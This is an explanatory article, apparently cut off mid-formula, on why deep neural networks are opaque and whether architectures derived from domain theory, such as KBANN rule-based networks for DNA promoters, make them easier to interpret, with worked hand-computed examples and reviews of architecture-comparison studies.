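# The black-box problem of deep neural networks and architecture design guided by domain theory

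## What a black box is in deep learning

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. People choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The network often works well, but the people who built it usually cannot explain how it reaches its answers, even though they can see every number in it. Engineers call such a model a black box. One proposed remedy is to derive the layout from what scientists know about the problem, such as the symmetries of a physical system or the pathways in a cell, instead of finding it by trial and error. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a network easier to understand, partly because they mean different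 things by "understand".

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, which shines when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts the lamp needs two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for up and 0 for down, and one output, which should be 1 for light and 0 for dark. Between them sit two hidden units, also called neurons. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by adjustable numbers, adds a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. The output unit multiplies the two hidden values by numbers of its own and adds them up, again with a constant. One choice of numbers that works is:

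h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

With both switches up, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The first hidden unit counts the raised switches and the second cancels the count when it reaches two. A different choice works just as well:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

Now nothing counts. One hidden unit responds when only the first switch is up, the other when only the second is.

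| Switches (x₁, x₂) | Counting: h₁, h₂ | Counting: output | Difference: h₁, h₂ | Difference: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both versions have the same architecture, which is the plan of layers, connections and operations that the designer fixes before training. They differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. From here on, "weights" includes the added constants that textbooks call biases, so the lamp example has nine weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an architecture as a set of possible networks with the same structure but different weights, from which training picks one.

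The designer also sets the training procedure: how to draw the starting weights, how to measure error (the loss), and how far to move at each step. The usual procedure is gradient descent. It works out how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and moves that weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − ε × slope of the loss

where ε is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose training has reached the counting weights, except that the final −2 still stands at −1. With both switches up the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, where it should be 0. Take squared error as the loss, set ε to 0.1, and adjust only the two output weights to keep the sums short. The slopes are 4 and 2, so the weights move from 1 and −1 to 0.6 and −1.2, and the output for two raised switches becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. That example is fixed. For a single raised switch, though,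 the output has fallen from a correct 1 to 0.6, and later steps will have to repair it.

In the last row of the table, where both switches are stuck halfway, one network predicts light and the other dark, and the four ordinary positions give no reason to prefer either. A learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every network has one, whether or not somebody chose it, and both its architecture and its training contribute to it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, observe that fitting procedures often favour smooth solutions even when nobody has asked for them. They advise scientists to steer this preference with domain knowledge rather than leave it to numerical accident.

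### Why reading the weights is not enough

According to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, the popular image classifier ResNet has about 50 million learned weights and performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. They point out that a list of all those operations would be a complete explanation of the result, but nobody could use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the full record of a computation amounts to a formal proof that a particular input gives a particular output, but is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

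The black-box problem is separate from secrecy. Some companies withhold their models' weights, so outsiders cannot inspect them. But *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes an unprecedented volume of trained networks in public repositories. Access to the weights of these networks does not by itself explain how they work.

We lack a description of a trained network that is short enough for a person to hold in mind. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. Yet even though every weight can be inspected after training, Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. They suggest that the trained network may not compress into a short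 description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, and a network that plays Go well has absorbed the game's complexity. A network that recognises everyday objects has likewise absorbed their complexity, because much of what it must learn follows from no general principle, such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns.

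Lillicrap and Kording allow that this conjecture may turn out wrong. Researchers have since had success analyzing a few small networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out one for modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, as a case where the actual algorithm may have been recovered. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes a middle position, that some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values should exist but might not satisfy anyone. The tic-tac-toe comparison suggests expecting success where the task itself has a compact theory, because a network for such a task could at least have a compact description.

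### Three questions about opacity

A loan applicant who has been turned down wants to know why the network gave that output for their input. Gilpin and colleagues liken this kind of explanation to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one run. A scientist or a regulator more often wants to know what the trained network computes in general, including on inputs nobody has tried. An explanation of one case may reveal little about the general rule. For example, when only the first switch is up, the two lamp networks have the same hidden values, 1 and 0, and the same output, so that case doesn't show whether the network counts or takes differences.

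A person could know exactly what a network computes and still not understand why training produced that network rather than another. Stein and Raidl call this gap learning opacity. They distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the trained network encodes. They trace learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as weather and ecosystems.

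One is feedback. In the worked step above, the correction to each output weight depended on the size of the error, and the error depended on both weights, so each change alters the slopes for the next step. In a realistic network, this happens across millions of weights. Researchers have struggled to find a tractable theory that describes this process in detail, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

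Training is also sensitive to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite work in which a network learned with one scheme for drawing these weights but failed to converge with another that differed in a single parameter. This is a looser sensitivity than the kind that limits weather forecasts, because the evidence comes from changing the scheme rather than slightly changing one weight. Finally, training depends on the data and their order. In one experiment they cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

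Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, think people do understand the learning recipe. The two views are compatible, because the update rule fits on one line and anyone can carry it out, but even experts often cannot predict what kind of network it will produce. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, and they add that hopes of reducing opacity other than by building interpretable systems from the outset "might be a pipe dream". Their argument does not establish that last claim. The counting weights are easy to read however training reached them, so opaque learning does not by itself rule out a readable result.

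### Explanations after training and by design

Researchers can try to answer the first two questions in two ways. One is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a model's behaviour after training. A common example is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. The other is intrinsic interpretability, which means building the model so that people can read the parts that compute its output. In a short decision tree, for example, the reader can follow the same branches as the computation. Intrinsic interpretability is a matter of degree, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even simple kinds of model become hard to interpret when they are very large or their inputs are strongly correlated.

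They also argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can follow, is a third variety because it aims to recover structure that is really in the network rather than an explanation that merely fits the outputs. It still counts as post-hoc under the definition just given, since the work begins after training. The difference they care about is better described as faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

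Agreement with a network's outputs is a weak test of an explanation of how it works. "The network takes the difference between the switches" correctly predicts the counting network's output in all four ordinary positions, but the network does not compute its output that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's, layer by layer.

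Even an explanation that meets a stricter standard may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the lamp problem, or XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units, small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found many parts of the network that reproduced its outputs without error, and for each part they found several consistent ways to read its units as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms, changed values inside the network, and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms predicted the changes perfectly, and each did so in more than one place in the network.

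Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that generalises well contains one true explanation. They also believe that a researcher's account that keeps predicting the activity at every layer is probably close to that explanation, since such success would otherwise be a miracle. The enumeration by Méloux and colleagues weakens the inference from passing a test to having found the true explanation, at least for the tests then in use and in networks of this size, but it does not refute the belief that one exists. Larger networks offer more places to look for an explanation, which does little to strengthen the inference.

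### A theory of the domain and a theory of the network

An accurate account of a network's arithmetic may still leave a scientist dissatisfied. Gambhir and colleagues split the problem in two. Interpretability, in their usage, concerns the model's structure: can a person understand, or at least approximate, how inputs and weights lead to the output? Explainability concerns its scientific content: can a person map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the field? For the lamp, "h₁ counts the raised switches" is an interpretation. Tying the count to the wiring in the wall would be an explanation in their sense. The first can exist without the second, and machine learning is not to blame for that. Astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple formulas whose every parameter they can read, and they cannot say why the formulas have that shape. (The vocabulary is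 unsettled. Gilpin and colleagues use "explainable" for models that are interpretable and can also answer questions, withstand audit and defend their results.)

The existing knowledge in this scheme is domain theory, which is organised knowledge of the problem itself, stated as rules, equations, symmetries, or known parts and their relations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with model theory, which concerns how neural networks represent things and how they generalise. For a network that predicts protein structures, domain theory is the biology of proteins. They hold that all interpretation requires model theory, whereas minimal knowledge of proteins should be enough to begin, and they hope that biologists will learn from the network. Gambhir and colleagues insist that there is no explainability without domain knowledge to compare against. They can both be right, because working out what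 a hidden unit computes is different from recognising it as something biologists have already named. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, however, domain theory alone is not enough to interpret a network.

The staircase shows the difficulty in miniature. Someone who knows the wiring knows that swapping the two switches makes no difference to the lamp, and can build this into the architecture by forcing each hidden unit to treat both inputs alike. That is a sound reason for a design, and it has real effects: it rules out the difference weights altogether. It leaves the counting weights in place. It also leaves these:

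h₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = 1 − h₁ − h₂

In this network, the first hidden unit responds when both switches are down, the second responds when both are up, and the output is 1 minus their sum. It gives the same output as the counting network at every switch position from fully down to fully up, including positions in between. A designer who had labelled the first hidden unit "number of switches up" in both networks would be right about the counting network and wrong about this one, and no test of the outputs in that range would reveal the mistake. Gambhir and colleagues similarly acknowledge that networks with physical laws built in are easier to relate to physics than ordinary ones but may still need further tools to interpret them. A reason for choosing an architecture does not by itself explain what the trained weights do, and it remains an open question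 how far a richer theory of the domain can help explain them in larger designs.

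## Why architectures are chosen by experience

Designers of large networks often have little domain knowledge to guide them, whereas someone who knows how a staircase lamp is wired has a reason for at least one feature of the network that predicts its state. In *On Matching ANN Structure to Problem Domain Structure* (1993), Lendaris, Zwick and Mathia called the choice of an architecture a "normally ad hoc process". *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, a 2019 Quanta Magazine article, similarly described engineers following a few rules of thumb, running perhaps 1,000 different networks and observing which one does the job. The mathematician Boris Hanin told the magazine that this is a tough way to work because the choices are infinite and nobody really knows which is best.

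### What general theory offers a designer

The best-known theoretical guarantee dates from 1989. Take any continuous function of the inputs over a bounded range, and any margin of error. Some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin over the whole range, provided the layer may have as many units as it needs. This is a universal approximation theorem, and with one input it is easy to see why it holds. Three hidden units

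h₁ = max(0, x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
h₃ = max(0, x − 3)

combine into h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, which stays at 0 until x reaches 1, climbs to 1 at x = 2, falls back to 0 at x = 3 and remains there. A row of overlapping triangles like this one, each scaled to the height of the target curve at its peak, traces the curve in straight segments. Narrower triangles trace it more closely.

The construction is in effect a lookup table, and it helps a designer very little. Filling in the table requires knowing the height of the curve at every peak, but training examples give it at only some points and leave the rest open, as they did for the lamp with its switches halfway. The table also grows quickly, from 100 entries for two inputs to ten billion for ten, if each input has ten readings. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. According to Quanta Magazine, very wide single-layer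 networks are extremely difficult to train.

Later results give designers more guidance. David Rolnick and Max Tegmark proved that, for a problem with 100 input variables, two layers with about 2¹⁰ units (roughly a thousand) can match one layer with 2¹⁰⁰. Jesse Johnson proved that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, the network cannot form a closed boundary around a cluster of points, however many layers it has. Designers should therefore avoid networks that are too shallow or too narrow, but these results leave nearly all other design choices open.

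There is also a limit to what general advice can achieve. Suppose someone has seen the lamp in three of its four switch positions and must predict the fourth. One rule that fits the three has the lamp lit in the fourth, and another has it dark. If the two rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, whatever its architecture. With ten switches there are 1,024 positions. After a learner has seen 1,000 of them, there are still 2²⁴ ways to fill in the remaining 24, and averaged over all of these, any learner gets 12 right. David Wolpert proved the general versions, the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. They imply that an architecture can beat guessing only by suiting the problems it is used on. Because the theorems average over every conceivable problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern, they leave open the possibility that some architectures do better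 than others on photographs or speech.

An experiment by Lendaris and colleagues shows that matching a network's structure to an assumed structure in the problem helps when the assumption is right and hurts when it is wrong. They used functions with true-or-false inputs. Some of these functions split into two parts that each need only some of the inputs. They trained one network in which every hidden unit received every input, and another with the same number of units in which they divided the inputs among the hidden units to match the split. On three-input functions that did split, the matched network learned in far fewer training cycles. On functions that did not, it had still failed after 100,000 cycles, while the fully connected network needed about 3,000. They then trained both networks on half of the possible input patterns of a function that splits, choosing a half that in principle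 contained all the necessary information. The matched network got every unseen pattern right, while the fully connected one averaged 55%, little better than chance. But the researchers had constructed these functions and knew how they split, whereas nobody has a comparable list of parts for the content of a photograph.

### More designs than anyone can train

Most current language models use the Transformer architecture. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through two alternating kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a workable range, and residual connections add each layer's input to its output.

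Researchers have proposed variants of all four components. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 of them: ten for attention, three for the feed-forward layers, two for normalisation and four for the residual connections. Taking at most one from each group gives 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 designs, a few of which coincide. Training one model with 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI accelerators, so training all 660 would take that machine more than 14 months. A large company could afford this, but if each of the model's 24 layers could have its own combination, there would be 660²⁴ designs, or more than 10⁶⁷, even before varying the depth, the width or the training settings.

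Walczak and Cerpa (1999), in *Heuristic Principles for the Design of Artificial Neural Networks*, drew the same conclusion about the much smaller networks of their day. To identify the best network, a designer would have to test every combination of learning algorithm and numbers of inputs, hidden layers and hidden units. In practice, designers test a few combinations and hope that what worked in one setting will work in the next.

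### Which improvements carry over

A small change to the feed-forward layer shows how this goes when it goes well. The usual layer computes

max(0, xW₁)W₂

where x is the vector at one position and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated versions such as

(max(0, xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where ⊗ multiplies matching entries, so that one set of hidden values can turn another up or down. To pay for the extra table V, he cut the number of hidden units by a third. The best version, which replaces the max with a smoother curve, lowered the error in predicting missing text from 1.677 to 1.633. In shorter runs, repeats of the same design had typically varied by 0.01 or less. Shazeer offered no reason for the improvement: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

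Most proposals do worse under controlled conditions. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million weights, keeping the training settings fixed. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mainly minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

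Gated layers were among the successes, but this was not independent confirmation, because Shazeer co-authored the comparison and had used the same family of code. Better evidence is that gated layers have since become standard in open language models, and Zhao and colleagues include one in their unmodified baseline.

Using fixed settings is a fair way to test whether a change helps without further work, but it may handicap a design that needs different settings. Narang and colleagues checked this for one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat their first attempt, and the best still fell short of the standard model.

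Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models, and trained the baseline from three random starts to see how much results vary by chance. Average accuracy over 12 language tests had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because 19 significance tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Two modifications passed, but one of them, HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps, then failed to train at 3 billion weights from all three random starts.

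| Design | Accuracy at 1.2 billion weights (%) | Accuracy at 3 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Softpick (ignores positions with below-average attention) | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm | 49.0 | training failed |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU (normalised attention, different gate) | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Sigmoid attention (scores each position independently) | 32.2 | 31.9 |

The paper's title is somewhat more pessimistic than these results. All seven promising designs that finished training at the larger size beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The unmodified model was trained only once at that size, so a poor run could have made all seven designs look better than they are. But the margins are several times the variation measured at the smaller size, so several of the gains are probably real. A designer still cannot predict their order, since the best design at 3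 billion weights had ranked only seventh at 1.2 billion. The choice of measure matters too. Sigmoid attention raised the error in predicting text by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on the tests by 16 points.

Meanwhile, the gated layer has acquired a partial explanation. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed very wide two-layer networks with random inputs, a case in which the mathematics of training becomes tractable. There, training removes some components of the error quickly and others slowly, and the condition number κ is the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. After t steps the loss is at most

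(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss

Under this bound, the loss falls to 1% of its starting value within about 460 steps when κ = 100 and about 44 when κ = 10. Lyu and colleagues showed that gating reduces κ by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. In experiments on realistic models, including the language model GPT-2, they found that gating did little to narrow the gap between error on training data and error on new data. Its main benefit seems to be faster fitting, which is a reason to use gated layers but isn't specific to language and doesn't help anyone understand what a given gated unit has learned to compute.

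### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference for earlier work with Benjamin Recht. His talk became famous for a line reported by Synced (2017): "Machine learning has become alchemy." According to Hutson's summary in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi complained that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. He and his colleagues later proposed modest remedies. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* lists deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

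Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued mainly from history, noting that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the criticism dangerous. Neural networks still lacked theoretical guarantees, and he believed the field had once abandoned them for more than ten years, even though they worked, because it demanded such guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

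In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people pass on what they had learned, because a newcomer cannot draw on the thousands of experiments behind an expert's intuition. He denied that he was asking for more mathematics. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun's examples give good reason to use methods that nobody can yet explain, and so does the gated layer, since nobody would have gained by waiting six years for an analysis. But they give no reason to avoid finding out which parts of a method matter. The controlled comparisons do show which parts matter, and they support Rahimi on the practical point, because without them designers would have adopted many changes that do nothing. According to VentureBeat, LeCun later rejected the "alchemy" label again, linking to a talk on why deep learning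 belongs to engineering science.

### Handing the search to a program

Neural architecture search automates the trial and error. A program proposes designs, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. The Evolved Transformer came from a search of this kind, which imitated natural selection and started from the original Transformer. When Narang and colleagues tested it, it beat the standard model on language understanding and question answering, roughly matched it on translation, and did far worse at summarising, scoring 10.8 against 17.8. It also ran more slowly. A design that scores best in the search can evidently be beaten on other tasks, just as a hand-made design can.

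In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported that drawing designs at random from the same set of candidates was competitive with the leading architecture search methods of the time. A plausible reason is that people choose the set. If they fill it with components that already work well together, most random designs will be decent, and much of the credit belongs to the designers' experience rather than to the search. Training every candidate also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Stier, 2024) develops models that predict a candidate's performance instead of measuring it, and models that generate more promising candidates.

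Finding a design by search does not make it easier to understand. A reader can learn from the search record that the program kept a design because it scored better than the others it tried, but not how the trained network reaches its outputs. For the lamp, a search might find that two hidden units are enough, but training could still give those units the counting weights, the difference weights or something else. Search could help indirectly by finding smaller networks, which leave less to examine. It could also reward readability directly if someone supplied a way to score it. The objectives that Stier analyses include correctness, robustness and energy consumption, which a program can measure far more easily than a person's understanding.

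### The knowledge that designers already use

Walczak and Cerpa thought it misleading to describe neural network design as blind experiment. They wrote that designers typically put a significant amount of domain knowledge into these networks, which people often regard as black boxes that mysteriously find patterns. They offered heuristics for incorporating that knowledge and reported finding optimal or near-optimal networks in a fraction of the time that exhaustive testing would take.

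The strongest support for this view is the convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image. It is based on the intuition that a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left, and a later section shows how mathematicians derive the layer from that fact. Connecting each pixel of a 32 × 32 greyscale image to each point of an output of the same size requires 1,048,576 weights, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution requires nine. Someone who chooses convolution because it has worked on other images is relying both on experience and on a fact about images that is already built into the layer.

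Other rules of thumb have been less durable. In 2019 Quanta Magazine described recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, as the type that seemed to work best for language. Two years later Narang and colleagues called the Transformer the de facto choice for sequences. It had displaced recurrent networks even though reading step by step sounds like a sensible match for language. Some researchers take such cases as evidence that general methods work better once there is enough data and computing power. At the least, an intuition about the domain can sound right without being what makes a network work. Even good domain knowledge may go into the choice of inputs or the number of hidden units, where it improves performance without giving any hidden unit a meaning that a person could check.

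### A proposed science of training

If trial and error persists because theory is missing, a better theory of networks may be the remedy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and simple empirical laws that relate performance to size and data. They also point to methods for finding training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one, and to behaviours that recur across very different networks. Lyu and colleagues' analysis of gated layers is work of this type.

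Stein and Raidl suspected that some of the opacity of learning is irreducible. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, because researchers can record every weight, slope and loss value during training and repeat the experiment at will. They see complexity as the obstacle, and physics has often dealt with complexity by describing averages instead of following every particle. Their optimism is largely a forecast for now, and they concede that people still discover training methods mostly by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

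With a mature learning mechanics, a designer could predict which architectures will train quickly and how performance will grow with size. The theory would be less useful for explaining what a particular hidden unit does, since it deals mainly with coarse statistics. Simon and colleagues leave that finer work to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing learning mechanics to physics. They also expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Networks built around the known parts of a problem, like the matched networks of 1993, are often small or handcrafted, so their designers may have to look to domain theory for guidance.

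## The case for building a network from a theory of its domain

Some designers base a network's structure on a theory of its domain. If biologists believe that a gene needs two binding sites in front of it, the designer creates one hidden unit for each site and a third unit that receives signals from both. Supporters expect people in the field to understand the network, because its units and connections correspond to things they already have names for. Supporters also expect to be able to test the theory by changing the design to fit a rival theory and seeing which network predicts better.

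*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) compares the approach to teaching. A teacher can define a class of objects for a student or show the student many examples, and a student who gets both can use each to fill gaps in the other. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Mo and Zhao, 2020) describes its version as building downward, starting with a network that could fit almost anything and using a single piece of knowledge to remove part of it. A traditional statistical model is built upward from nothing, so every term in its formula is an assumption that may be wrong. Biologists have applied the approach on a larger scale in visible neural networks, whose units stand for genes and pathways (discussed in a later section).

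### From rules to a network

Towell and Shavlik's procedure, KBANN, begins with rules such as "A if B and C". Each conclusion becomes a unit, each basic fact becomes an input, and each dependency becomes a connection with a large weight. The units use a smooth switch:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − threshold))

where the total is the weighted sum of the incoming values. An output near 1 means true and an output near 0 means false. Towell and Shavlik call the threshold a bias and subtract it, so a threshold of 6 is the same as an added constant of −6 in the lamp example.

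Each condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, a value that worked well in their experiments. The threshold for an AND rule with P conditions is (P − ½) × 4, which is 6 for two conditions. If B and C are both true, the total is 8, which exceeds the threshold by 2, and the output is 0.88. If only one is true, the total is 4 and the output is 0.12. If neither is true, the output is 0.002. A condition that must be false gets a weight of −4 and doesn't count towards P. For an OR rule the threshold is 2, so one true condition is enough to bring the output to 0.88.

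Suppose A follows from B and C together, and also from D and E together. If all four conditions fed directly into A with a threshold of 6, B and D together would wrongly activate it. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own hidden unit and joins the two with an OR unit.

At this stage the network gives the same answers as the rules, including the wrong ones. So that training can correct them, KBANN then adds any inputs that an expert considers relevant but no rule mentions, extra hidden units if the user asks for them, and connections with weights near zero between all units in neighbouring layers. Gradient descent can now weaken a condition that the examples contradict, or turn one of the near-zero connections into a new condition.

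Such a network needs a different training loss from the squared error in the lamp example. The slope of squared error contains the factor output × (1 − output), which is close to zero when a unit's output is near 0 or 1. KBANN's units start out with outputs in that range, even when they are wrong. For an output of 0.99 that should be 0, the slope is only about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy, which cancels this factor and makes the correction in this example more than a hundred times larger.

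### The promoter test

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase binds. In Towell and Shavlik's main test, each example was a sequence of 57 DNA letters, with four inputs per letter for A, G, C and T. The rules, taken from the biological literature, required a promoter to have the right conformation (the twist of the DNA) and contact at two places, about 35 and 10 letters before the gene's starting point. Each place had to match one of four patterns, such as TATAAT for the nearer one.

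The data set contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules alone classified all 106 as non-promoters, because they required exact matches to typical patterns and real promoters vary. After training, KBANN made fewer errors on unseen sequences than any of six programs that learned from examples alone, including a decision-tree learner, a nearest-neighbour method and a standard network with 23 hidden units. It also did better than two methods that biologists had proposed. FOCL, a program that revises rules directly, had an error rate of 14.2% after learning from 80 sequences, compared with 7.5% for KBANN.

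The rules helped most when examples were scarce. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the standard network's, but with 80 sequences the gap was only about four points. In a second task, finding the points where a cell cuts unneeded DNA out of a gene, the standard network overtook KBANN by about two points when both were trained on the largest set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the theory for that task was too sparse, or that it kept the network from reaching a better solution far from the rules.

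They also tested which part of the design was responsible by keeping the layout that the promoter rules had produced but replacing the large starting weights with small random ones. This network did worse than KBANN and no better than the standard network, which suggests that the layout alone did not help. That seems to conflict with the 1993 experiment by Lendaris and colleagues, in which matching the structure alone made a large difference. But Lendaris and colleagues removed the connections that did not fit the problem, whereas KBANN adds connections between all units in neighbouring layers. Most of the theory in KBANN is in the starting weights, and without the large weights little distinguishes the unit for one binding site from the unit for the other.

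The theory did not have to be very accurate. Towell and Shavlik deliberately introduced errors into it and compared the resulting KBANN networks with the standard one. KBANN still performed better when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, or when they deleted up to 10% of the rules. It performed worse when they reversed 30% of the conditions, so that the rules required what they should have forbidden. Training can evidently discard an irrelevant condition more easily than it can correct a false one.

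### Reading the rules back out

Towell and Shavlik list as one of KBANN's limitations that the concepts it learns are "incomprehensible to humans". The trained promoter network has about 3,000 connections, and many small weights can together outweigh a large one. So people can read the starting network, but they need another procedure to read the trained one. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) provides such a procedure, which explains the network post hoc but takes its vocabulary from the network's design.

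An obvious method is to search each unit for every combination of inputs that exceeds its threshold. For the promoter network, this produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, even with a cap on the search. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules were variations on one pattern, "at least M of these N conditions", and designed a method to look for that pattern directly. It groups connections with similar weights and sets each weight to its group's average. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11, three connections that average 6.1 and four that average 1.1. One large connection and all four small ones total 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large ones total 12.2, which is above it. The small connections never change the result, so the method deletes them and writes the rule "true if at least 2 of these 3 are true". Before writing the final rules, it retrains the thresholds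 to make up for these simplifications.

The method assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. This is only roughly true at the start, since an AND unit that receives two values of 0.88 outputs 0.74, but a steeper switch brings the outputs closer to 0 and 1. The method also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit essentially unchanged. If training had turned the unit for the nearer binding site into a detector of something else, the extracted rule would still use the old name. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the trained networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

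The extracted promoter rules were about as accurate on unseen sequences as the networks they came from. There were fewer extracted rules than original ones, with roughly the same number of conditions. Towell and Shavlik call the extracted rules "somewhat murky" but far clearer than the network, and note that the rules resemble the scoring tables biologists already use. They based this judgement on counts of rules and conditions and their own reading, and did not ask biologists to use the rules.

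The rules are less successful at explaining the network. They gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training sequences, but on only 10% of the sequences that the network got wrong. The 10% must come from very few cases, since the overall agreement leaves room for few errors. In the gene-cutting task, agreement was 93% overall and 31% on the network's errors. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a mistaken network there are correct. The rules may therefore be a good refinement of the biologists' theory, but someone investigating one of the network's mistakes would usually find that the rules do not reproduce it.

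This process can produce both revised and new knowledge. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted corrected versions of the original rules and also rules for features that the network had constructed during training. But KBANN does not add hidden units once training has begun. When Opitz and Shavlik, in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, left one rule out of a small artificial theory, KBANN could not learn the concept completely even after training on every possible example. Their program TopGen searches for the units most responsible for errors and adds new units there. A later program, REGENT, also recombines and mutates whole networks, starting from the one that the theory produces. It made significantly fewer errors than KBANN and TopGen on three DNA problems. The new units can supply what the theory lacks, but they can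 draw on any of the inputs and don't correspond to anything biologists had named, so the theory's terms describe less of the final network as more units are added.

### A network for travel choices

Wang, Mo and Zhao used less theory and put it into the architecture itself. They wanted to predict how people choose between ways of travelling. Economists usually assume that a traveller assigns a utility to each option and picks the highest. The utility of option k is

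Uₖ = Vₖ + εₖ

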